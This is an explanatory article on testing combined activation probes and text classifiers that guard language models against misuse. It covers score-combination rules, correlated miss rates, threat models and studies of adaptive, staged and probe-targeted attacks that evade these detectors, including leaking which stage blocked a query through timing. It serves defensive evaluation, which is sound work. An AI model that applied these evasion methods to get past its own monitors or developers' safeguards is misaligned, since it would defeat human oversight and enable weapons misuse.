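# Testing activation probes and text classifiers together against adaptive attackers

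## How probes and text classifiers guard a model together

Activation probes and text classifiers are detectors that AI developers run alongside a large language model to catch attempts at misuse. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text, and scores them for harm. A text classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt, the response or both, and scores the words. Developers add these detectors because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusals. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both described production systems that combine probes with text classifiers, and Google DeepMind published work on the combination. These systems are mostly meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological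 or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

How to attack such a system fairly and interpret the result depends on what each detector receives and how the system combines their scores.

### From activations to a running score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as its input. The activations hold information the model has computed about the text so far. The software normally discards them after use, but a probe reuses them.

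The simplest type is the linear probe, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose for Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a single number called a logit. A standard formula, the sigmoid function, converts the logit into the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. A higher logit gives a higher probability.

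One odd token can produce a high logit by accident, so the probe smooths its scores over time. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In use, they keep a running score that blends each new logit with the previous score, which requires storing only one number. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) weights the two equally for a probe of this type. With that weighting, if the running score is −4 and the next token scores +3, the new score is −0.5, still on the harmless side of zero. A second +3 in a row raises it to 1.25, on the harmful side.

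The labels used to train such a probe apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an exchange while the model is still writing. A harmless exchange and a harmful one may share the same harmless opening, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% score on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the training toward the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. This weighting adds almost no penalty when the probe rates the shared opening as harmless, but it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. On recorded jailbreaks, the smoothing and the weighting each lowered attack success, and the two together lowered it most. Reading every layer of the model also worked better than reading a few.

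Probes are attractive because they take much less compute than text classifiers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the paper puts an all-layer probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for one pass through a text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

### What a text classifier receives

Text classifiers are usually language models fine-tuned to judge harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first-generation system, which used two. An input classifier read the prompt, and an output classifier read only the response, updating its score at every token so that the system could cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content.

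The output classifier never received the prompt, so it could miss responses that look innocent alone but are harmful when read with the prompt. An exchange classifier judges the prompt and response together. It assesses the prompt first, then the response in batches of tokens as the model writes, with the prompt still in its input. Anthropic's exchange classifier was harder to jailbreak than the older pair of separate classifiers, but it needed about 50% more computation.

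### Thresholds and false positives

The developer sets a threshold score above which an exchange is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of benign traffic that is wrongly flagged. In a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that it blocks out of caution. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives in order to miss fewer harmful requests.

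A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) includes two text classifiers built to catch prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts, which makes it unusable. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of benign prompts, but it caught only 8% of the injections hidden in outside content and none of the plainly harmful requests.

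To compare detectors fairly, researchers usually adjust each one to flag the same share of the same benign traffic before comparing what each misses. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and text classifiers this way, setting each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce a thousand refusals.

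The choice of benign traffic also matters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect, in that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Two detectors that flag everyday chat at the same rate may still flag a chemist's benign requests at quite different rates.

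### Constitutional Classifiers++

The production system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and is the best-documented case of a probe and a text classifier working together. It is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The first detector is a linear probe on Sonnet 4.5's activations. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an exchange classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. Because the first stage escalates instead of refusing, the system can tolerate many false alarms from it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary for general readers, compares this escalation to passing a request up to a manager.

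The probe keeps a say after it escalates. The final score is a weighted sum of the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the text classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with an illustrative threshold of zero, the system would allow the exchange despite the probe's positive score. If the classifier had given −2 instead, the final score would have been 0.20 and the system would have blocked the exchange. Anthropic combines the scores because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes.

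Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which detectors score live traffic without acting on it. The flag rate, the share of queries the system would have refused, was 0.05%. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the false-positive rate is at most about that. The paper gives these figures for the designs Anthropic tried along the way:

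| Design | Compute, relative to the first row | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The combined system uses roughly 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and eight times less than the cascade of two text classifiers. The first stage of that earlier cascade ran a language model on all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute. Using a probe for the first stage eliminates nearly all of that compute. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% total overhead on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

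The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt a system of that type, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The measurements come from different periods, so the small differences among the last three rows may not mean much. On these numbers, the probe's main benefits are less computation at a similar refusal rate and better resistance to human red-teaming (attacks by people hired or rewarded to break the system).

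### Other pairings

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using detectors that read only the prompt. They set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. A prompted language model decides the cases in between. Calling the language model on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide.

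The paper's most useful results concern distribution shift, meaning traffic that differs from the data a detector learned from. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. A plain linear probe, which averages its score over every token, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because a few harmful sentences barely change the average over a very long prompt. A redesigned probe, which takes the highest score from any ten-token window, missed only 3.0% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts. It still missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise the request. Google used these findings in developing the probes it now runs on Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

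OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a different arrangement. Activation classifiers monitor the two larger GPT-5.6 models as they write. If the pattern of activations looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. A topic filter runs alongside this, using both activation-based and text-based classifiers. If any one of them flags the content, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company built on this system for a later model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic has extended its use of probes to cyber misuse.

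### Static, adaptive and universal attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, without feedback from the system under test. Attackers design or revise an adaptive attack using knowledge of the system or feedback from it.

A defence can look much weaker against an adaptive attacker than against fixed prompts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defence that adds safety instructions around each prompt and has the model re-read its own answer before release. The protected model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the test used 300 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard test set. With one fixed prompt per goal, attacks succeeded on 9.7% of goals. When a second language model wrote the prompts, with up to ten tries per goal and a look at each reply before the next try, success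 rose to 45.0%. The defence, the protected model and the grader were unchanged. Much of the rise came from repeated tries. On a sample of 100 goals, an attacker that learned only that each try had failed still succeeded on 41.

Their defence is modest and contains no probe, but the pattern is common. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

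Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that works across most or all harmful questions in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Studies define "universal" differently. Sharma and colleagues require the attack to succeed on "the vast majority" of queries and produce highly detailed answers, while OpenAI requires it to work across many prohibited requests without redesign.

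### Why the pair needs its own test

An attacker has to get past the whole system, so testing a probe and a text classifier separately does not show how well they work together. Suppose each misses 10% of a set of attacks, and the system blocks whatever either one flags. The pair misses 1% of the attacks if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. An adaptive attacker searches for attacks that both miss, so even the overlap measured on old attacks may underestimate how often both will fail. Separate tests can also make the system look weaker than it is, because beating the probe with one prompt and the text classifier with another does not show that any single prompt beats both. The results of Nasr and colleagues are among the strongest evidence for adaptive testing, but they attacked each defence in isolation.

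The order of the detectors matters too, because in a cascade the second detector never receives what the first one lets through. In an early version of Bayoumi and colleagues' defence, a classifier screened the prompts and the system protected only those the classifier flagged. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful goals as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks. Constitutional Classifiers++ has a much better screen but the same structure, so its text classifier can help only with exchanges that the probe escalates.

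Some failures come from outside both detectors. During Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the serving software, which sent up to 128 more tokens of the answer after the output classifier had flagged it.

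## What counts as getting past both detectors

An attempt is a joint bypass if the combined safeguard does not block it and the model's answer is both harmful and useful. A prompt that gets past the detectors but draws a vague answer does not count, and neither does a detailed answer that the system withholds. Usefulness has to be graded. Whether the system blocks an attempt depends on the two detectors' scores and the rule that turns them into a decision, so changing the rule can change what the attacker has to do even when the detectors stay the same.

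### Three ways to combine the scores

Under an either-flags rule, the system blocks an exchange if either the probe's logit or the text classifier's logit exceeds its threshold. To get past both detectors, an attacker has to keep both logits at or below their thresholds on the same exchange.

In a cascade, the text classifier runs only if the probe's score reaches the escalation threshold. In the simplest version, the classifier then decides alone. An attacker can therefore get through either by keeping the probe's score below the threshold or by letting the exchange escalate and keeping the classifier's score low.

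With a weighted average, the system runs both detectors and blocks the exchange if the weighted sum of their logits exceeds a single threshold. A very low score from one detector can therefore offset a high score from the other.

Anthropic's production system uses a cascade and then a weighted average, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The table shows the results of all four arrangements on three exchanges with invented logits, using an escalation threshold of −3 and a blocking threshold of 0.

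| Probe logit | Classifier logit | Either flags | Plain cascade | Weighted average | Cascade, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +2 | Block | Block | Allow (−0.2) | Allow (−0.2) |
| −4 | +6 | Block | Allow | Block (+0.5) | Allow |
| +3 | −2 | Block | Allow | Block (+0.75) | Block (+0.75) |

In the top row, the classifier alone would block the exchange, since a logit of +2 corresponds to an 88% estimated probability of harm. But 0.55(−2) + 0.45(2) = −0.2, so Anthropic's rule would allow it. The classifier's logit would have to exceed 2.44 to outweigh the probe. In the middle row, the classifier would give a probability of harm close to 100% if it ran, but it does not run in either cascade because the probe's score of −4 is below the escalation threshold.

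With these thresholds, the either-flags rule is the strictest, since the other rules allow everything it allows. But it also raises a false alarm whenever either detector does, so it isn't necessarily the best choice. If each detector flags 0.1% of benign traffic, the pair flags between 0.1% and 0.2%. A developer who cannot go above 0.1% then has to raise the thresholds, which lets more attacks through. A fair comparison of rules, like one of single detectors, therefore holds the false-positive rate equal.

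Staying below the escalation threshold may also be harder than the example suggests. Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so an attacker who wants to avoid the classifier altogether has to make a harmful exchange score among the least suspicious 94.5%. That is more demanding than keeping it out of the 0.05% that the whole system refuses.

The attacker's task differs in other systems. In the two-threshold cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a lenient verdict from the language model doesn't help an attacker whose exchange scores above the upper threshold. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system, an attacker has to avoid triggering any topic classifier or get the safety reasoner to allow the content.

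### What counts as a block

The detectors score an exchange while the model is writing, so an attempt has to keep its scores within the allowed range until the model has written the harmful part of the answer. In their tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues graded the model's whole answer for harm but counted an attack as caught if the detector flagged the exchange at any point. As they note, this may underestimate attack success, because the user may have read most of the answer before a late flag.

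If a probe can pause or escalate an answer, the tester has to decide whether that counts as a block before counting successes. The same question arises in Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which studied gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. Some gates were language-model judges that could answer "review", which passes the action to a human. One judge gave that answer on 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. It missed 1.4% of those actions if "review" counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Switching between the two counts reversed five of the study's conclusions.

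### Why miss rates cannot be multiplied

Developers often justify a pair of detectors by multiplying their miss rates. Suppose the probe misses 10% of a set of attacks, the text classifier misses 8%, and the system uses the either-flags rule. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.8%. This figure is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the classifier also misses 8% of the attacks that the probe misses.

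Of 1,000 attacks, the probe misses 100 and the classifier misses 80. If no attack is in both groups, the pair misses none. If all 80 of the classifier's misses are among the probe's 100, the pair misses 80. The individual miss rates therefore allow any joint miss rate from 0% to 8%, and at 8% the pair is no better than the classifier alone.

Where the true figure falls depends on the correlation between the misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two detectors that score the same input. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and correlation ρ,

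joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

For rates of 10% and 8%, the square root is about 0.081. A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 3.2%, four times what it would be if the misses were independent. Because the two detectors miss different numbers of attacks, the highest possible correlation is about 0.88, which gives a joint miss rate of the full 8%. The second detector can still help when the correlation is positive. At 3.2%, the pair misses less than half as many attacks as the classifier alone.

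Published miss rates for individual detectors often leave a wide range of possible miss rates for the pair. On the same disguised attacks, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 20.7%. From these two rates alone, a system that flags an attack when either detector does could miss anywhere from 0% to 20.7%. It would miss 8.8% if the two detectors' misses were independent.

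In a plain cascade, an attack gets through if either detector misses it. If the probe fails to escalate 10% of attacks and the classifier would clear 8%, the cascade misses between 10% and 18%, with the lowest rate when the detectors' misses overlap most. Having detectors that miss different attacks therefore hurts a plain cascade, though it helps under the either-flags rule. Developers reduce the cascade's misses by setting the escalation threshold low, so that the probe escalates almost every attack. With a weighted average of the two scores, the same two miss rates allow a combined miss rate anywhere from 0% to 18%, depending on how far each score lies from its threshold.

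Yang's measurements show how far off multiplying miss rates can be. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Multiplying their miss rates gives a prediction that both would miss 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. When Yang paired one of those judges with a set of 174 text-matching rules, which missed 13.4%, the prediction was 1.4% and the result was 1.3%. Detectors that work in very different ways may therefore be close to independent, although Yang's data were too sparse to establish this for the rules and the judges.

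Near-independence is of limited use if one detector is weak. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions they were not written for. Improving one detector also may not help the pair. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter way of counting, but it caught nothing that any three judges together had missed. Yang did not test an adaptive attacker and warns against treating near-independence as protection from one.

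### Do probes and text classifiers make different errors?

It is unclear whether a probe and a text classifier behave more like Yang's two judges or more like the judge and the rules. They take different inputs, but both depend on what a language model has learned about text. Reading activations does not guarantee independent errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested how well probes on several models and the models' own text answers judged whether claims were true. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated across models as the errors in the text answers. The study did not pair a probe with a text classifier or look for harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence.

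The best direct evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They scored about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming on CBRN topics, all by red-teamers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers. The detectors were a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third as large. For each pair of detectors, they computed the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two rank the exchanges by suspiciousness. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers.

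The combined scores fit that result. Averaging the probe's logit with the Haiku classifier's gave the lowest attack success rate of any combination, much lower than either detector alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' logits brought only a modest gain, although that pair costs more to run. The probe's advantage is more surprising because its training labels came from another text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, and its examples came from the same data as the other detectors', so one might have expected it to inherit their blind spots.

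The size of the gain is less certain. For each pair, the researchers chose the weight that minimised attack success on the test set, so the reported results somewhat overstate the gain. This bias is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. The production weights are also close to equal.

A larger problem is that a rank correlation over all 7,000 exchanges reveals little about the few that get past the probe. The attack success rate against the probe on this kind of data was about 1.4%, which would be roughly 100 exchanges. If an exchange is flagged whenever either detector flags it, the pair's performance depends on how many of those 100 the classifier catches. Two detectors could rank the obvious attacks quite differently and still miss the same subtle ones. A count of the exchanges that each detector missed, and that both missed, would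 show how well the pair does on this data set.

Even that count would cover only attacks already written, which the red-teamers could not revise after learning how this probe and this classifier scored them. Anthropic later had human red-teamers attack the assembled production system, and that test is better evidence of how well the pair resists attack.

### An attack aimed at one detector

If probes and text classifiers respond to different features, an attack that fools one should often fail against the other. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this for prompt injection in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*. They compared a probe on one late layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a text classifier from ProtectAI. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts. They then used full access to the model and the probe to optimise an attack that would evade the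 probe while the model still followed the injected instruction. They did not use the text classifier in the optimisation.

| Detector | Recall on plain injections | Recall after the attack on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.475 |
| Text classifier | 0.625 | 0.600 |

Under the attack, the probe went from catching every injection to catching fewer than half, while the share caught by the text classifier barely changed. Wen and colleagues conclude that the attack exploited how this particular probe reads the activations and did not disguise injections in general. They recommend using the probe alongside other defences rather than on its own.

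The result supports using two kinds of detector, but it doesn't show that the pair withstood the attack. If an alarm from either detector counts as a catch, the pair would have missed nothing before the attack, because the probe caught everything. Afterwards, the probe missed 52.5% and the classifier missed 40%. The pair would miss 21% if those misses were independent, and could miss up to 40% depending on how much they overlap. The attack may therefore have seriously weakened the pair even though it ignored the text classifier, because the classifier was already missing more than a third of plain injections.

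The experiment also tested transfer in only one direction and on one small model. Elsewhere, probes have failed against attacks that were not aimed at them. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a middle-layer probe on 800 prompts from eight separate searches, only one of which had targeted that probe. On Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, the probe blocked 30 of them. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily, the equivalent probe blocked 514 of 800, but most of those 514 would have failed anyway.

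The rank correlation and the transfer result describe how the detectors behave on attacks chosen for another purpose, so neither limits what an attacker can do by targeting both detectors. Such an attacker looks for new exchanges that both detectors score as harmless but that still produce a useful answer. These exchanges could be very rare in every recorded set and still be easy to find with a directed search.

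The pair could also be stronger than the separate results suggest. A change that lowers the probe's score might raise the classifier's, and a disguise that gets past both might make the answer useless. Only an attack on the pair can show which of these happens.

### Attacking the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three measurements that researchers tend to confuse. In the first, a tester attacks each detector separately and records which harmful requests get past it. This shows whether the same requests get past both, but the prompts that succeed may differ between detectors. In the second, the tester scores both detectors on the same prompts, which gives the joint miss rate in the formula above, but only for those prompts. In the third, the tester optimises each attempt against the complete system. Only the third measures what a developer faces, and neither of the others puts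 a bound on it.

They made all three measurements on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests and repeating each search three times. The safeguards included two probes and a guard model, a text classifier with 8 billion parameters. The assembled system used the either-flags rule, so any one safeguard could block an attempt.

On static prompts, the middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93, meaning that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random benign one 93% of the time, and it blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the search had adapted to it.

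When the researchers attacked the safeguards separately, the correlation between successes against this probe and successes against the guard model was only 0.06. It was low because the guard model blocked nearly everything, which left little variation to correlate, while the probe contributed almost nothing. The figure is therefore not evidence that the two make a good pair. The other correlations were hard to interpret because no pair of safeguards was clearly above 0.62, the correlation between two runs of the same search against the unprotected model. Those two runs correlated mainly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

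Attacks on the assembled system succeeded more often than separate tests of its safeguards predicted. Without the guard model, the six remaining safeguards let through 57% of requests. The separate tests had predicted 47%, the share of requests that beat all six individually. The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but some of it may be chance in the search. When a search succeeds partly by luck, the overlap between two separate runs understates what one run can do. Two simple text filters that blocked none of the adapted prompts also showed a gap, letting through 72% together against a prediction of 65%.

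The full system let through 2.3% with the guard model included, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. Too few attacks succeeded to show whether the probes and other safeguards added anything. None of the four pairs that the researchers attacked as complete systems combined a probe with the guard model, so the study does not measure the combination that Anthropic and others use.

A tester could attack the probe and the text classifier together, using the production rule and thresholds, then run the same search with the same budget against each detector alone and against the unprotected model. Without the unprotected run, a detector that blocks nothing can appear to share its failures with another detector. In the Vicuna tests, two safeguards correlated perfectly on the 800 shared prompts because neither blocked any of them.

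The tester would record both scores for every attempt. In a cascade, the live system runs the text classifier only on exchanges that the probe escalates, so the tester would need to run it on the rest afterwards. The scores would show whether an attacker is beating both detectors or only avoiding the text classifier. An attacker who beats both can only be stopped with a better detector, but a lower escalation threshold might be enough to stop one who only avoids the text classifier.

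One kind of attack is not enough to test a safeguard, because it can make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main search recombined stock sentences, and the guard model let through 3% of the search's attempts. In a second search, a language model rewrote the requests, and the guard model let through 19%, even though this search tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. Every other safeguard did better against the second search, as one would expect since it tried fewer prompts.

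A failed search is also only limited evidence that no successful attack exists. On Llama-2, none of 300 attempts got through the full system. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no successful attack found within the search budget, not as a measured rate of zero.

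## What the attacker is assumed to know and to reach

The same search for a working attack may fail if the attacker learns only that the system refused, but succeed if the attacker also learns which detector caused the refusal. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows about the system and which parts they can query. The threat model should cover the probe and the text classifier separately, because attackers reach them in different ways.

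### Opacity and separability

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker's access along two axes. Most of them are from FAR.AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

Opacity describes how much of each component the attacker can see. With black-box access, the attacker sees only each detector's yes-or-no decision and the model's text. With white-box access, the attacker sees the scores and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move a score. Partial access, such as scores without weights, lies between the two.

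Separability is how far the attacker can query each component alone, and McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three levels. With separable access, the attacker can run any component on any input. With semi-separable access, every query has to go through the whole system, but the attacker can tell which component blocked it. With inseparable access, the attacker learns only what the system as a whole did. Separable access to a live system is unlikely, since anyone who could run the model alone would have no need to get past its detectors. McKenzie and colleagues consider it anyway, because an attacker may have such access to a similar system and could develop an attack there to use on the live one.

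A probe and a text classifier differ on these axes. A probe takes the protected model's activations as input, and computing those activations requires the model's weights. If the developer keeps the weights private, an outsider can reach the probe only through the live system, so the probe is black-box and at most semi-separable.

The text classifier takes the prompt and the response as input, and the attacker already has both. Outsiders don't have Anthropic's exchange classifier, but they can score the same text with an openly available classifier or train a substitute, then try the resulting attacks on the real system. An attacker can therefore practice offline against something like the text classifier, but not against the probe.

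That advantage disappears when the protected model is open, as with companies that host models such as Qwen or Kimi. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that security should depend on a secret key, not on hiding how the system works. The attacker knows the monitoring method and can query the model without limit, but never learns whether the monitor flagged anything, because the monitor does not block answers.

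An attacker with a copy of the detector can search offline for prompts that evade it. Aremu and colleagues tested two open text classifiers and an ordinary probe, each set to flag 1% of benign traffic. Attacks built this way got at least 79% of harmful responses past each detector. Their method trains the model so that harmful answers shift its activations in a secret direction, which the attacker cannot copy without the key. It cut the evasion rate by more than half.

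The 79% figure overstates how much the copy helped. One of the same searches had already got 75% to 90% of harmful responses past these three detectors without using any monitor. The test also treats an ordinary probe as public. A company that hosts an open model but keeps its probe private would face attackers who have only an imperfect substitute for that probe.

Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, measured what an attacker gains from querying a probe alone. The probe was meant to detect high-stakes conversations from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The attacker was another language model, which had no access to weights or gradients but received feedback after each batch of attempts. With GPT-5 as the attacker, the probe missed 8% of the high-stakes examples in the first batch and 64% in the second half of the run. The feedback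 did not help a weaker attacker, GPT-OSS-120B, against which the probe missed about 4% throughout.

This task was easier than a joint bypass because the attacker wrote both sides of each conversation and did not have to get a harmful answer out of a guarded model. The result shows how quickly an attacker can fool a probe they can query freely, which is a reason not to offer the probe as a separate service.

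### What STACK found

McKenzie and colleagues built a pipeline around Qwen3-14B, an open model, with one text classifier screening the prompt and another screening the response. Both classifiers used a general-purpose Gemma 2 model, prompted with instructions and a few examples. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a set of weapons questions that have no plausible innocent purpose, and an attack counted as successful only if a grader gave the answer the highest marks for harm.

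| Attack | What the attacker could see | Success on ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Best non-adaptive attack | Nothing about the classifiers | 0% |
| Staged attack, transferred | Full view of a substitute pipeline | 33% |
| Staged attack on the target | Which stage blocked each query | 71% |

A staged attack targets the components one at a time and then combines the results. A developer who ran only the non-adaptive attack would have concluded that the pipeline stopped every attack.

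The difference between 71% and 33% does not isolate the value of knowing which stage acted, because the transferred attack also used a different search and far less compute. To save time, the researchers chose their best transferred candidates using the target's individual classifiers, which an attacker with inseparable access could not do. They argue that they could have made the selection through the whole pipeline, but they did not test this, so 33% may be too high for a true outsider with that budget. The 71% is also the best result from four finished attacks.

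The pipeline contained no probe, so neither figure is an estimate for a system like Anthropic's. A staged attack needs a way to make progress against each component, and when the model is private, a substitute for the probe is harder to obtain than a substitute text classifier. Nobody has yet published the same experiment with a probe in the pipeline.

The thresholds favoured the defender. McKenzie and colleagues set every pipeline to refuse 15% of benign queries, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. Their benign set included questions that models often refuse by mistake, so the same thresholds would refuse a smaller share of everyday chat. Even so, 15% is far above the 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat. At a realistic threshold, these classifiers would have missed more attacks. On the other hand, they were much less specialised than the ones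 Anthropic trains.

### What each level of access can establish

The table lists common kinds of access, from least to most.

| What the tester gets | What the test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One flag per query, with no sign of which detector acted | Whether an outsider can beat the whole system within the budget | Which detector failed, and how a better-informed attacker would do |
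| A flag that also shows which stage acted | Where attempts stop, and whether that signal helps the attacker | How close each attempt came |
| Both detectors' scores on every attempt | Whether an attack beats both detectors or avoids one, and by what margin | Whether an outsider without the scores would find the same attack |
| Each detector to query alone | The weaknesses of each, and how far they overlap | Whether any single attempt beats the assembled system |
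| Weights of the model, the probe and the classifier | How the pair holds up when nothing about it is secret | How likely a real attacker is to get that far |

The meaning of a success or failure depends on the attacker's access. A joint bypass found by an attacker who sees only one flag per query is alarming, because an ordinary user could have found it. A failure at that level is weak evidence of robustness, since the attacker had little to work with. When the attacker has full weights, a success shows that a bypass exists but not that an outsider could find it. A serious search that fails even with this access is the best evidence of robustness that testing can offer.

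Real tests often combine access levels from different rows. Wen and colleagues had full access to the model and the probe but left the text classifier out of their search. Their result therefore belongs in the bottom row only for the probe, and it does not measure what an attacker could do with the classifier as well.

A single access label for the whole test can hide differences between the attacker's access to the probe and to the classifier. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access can include the model's activations and the responses of its input and output classifiers. A tester could have both and still never see the probe's score, because the activations are only the probe's input. A report on a probe and a classifier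 tested together should therefore state the access to each separately.

### Assumptions that reports often omit

Many reports state whether the attacker had the model's weights and stop there. Several other conditions can change the result just as much.

First, an attacker may be able to tell which component blocked a query from how the refusal looks and how long it takes. A detector may return a fixed message while the model's own refusals vary, or an early detector may answer faster than a late one. McKenzie and colleagues found in 2025 that the interface to Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer the same about GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every stage even after one has flagged the query.

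Running every stage on all traffic fits badly with a cascade like Anthropic's, because running the text classifier on every exchange would give up most of the compute that the probe saves. Anthropic's final score adds the two logits together, so there may be no single layer to name as the one that blocked. But if the second stage causes a delay that users can measure, the delay would reveal that the probe had escalated the exchange, even when the system then allowed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system may leak similar information, since it pauses an answer when activations look dangerous. Testers can check whether such delays are visible from outside and report the result.

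The attacker's access also depends on what else the developer has made public. Some companies offer a moderation service that lets anyone submit text and see how a classifier rates it. If the pipeline uses that classifier or a closely related one, the attacker has something close to separable access to half of the pair. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to expose safeguard classifiers, or models closely related to them, through such services or as open weights.

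*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a probe can transfer between a model and another distilled from it, so an attacker with an open model closely related to the protected one might be able to build a rough substitute for the probe. It is unknown how well attacks on such a substitute would work against a production probe.

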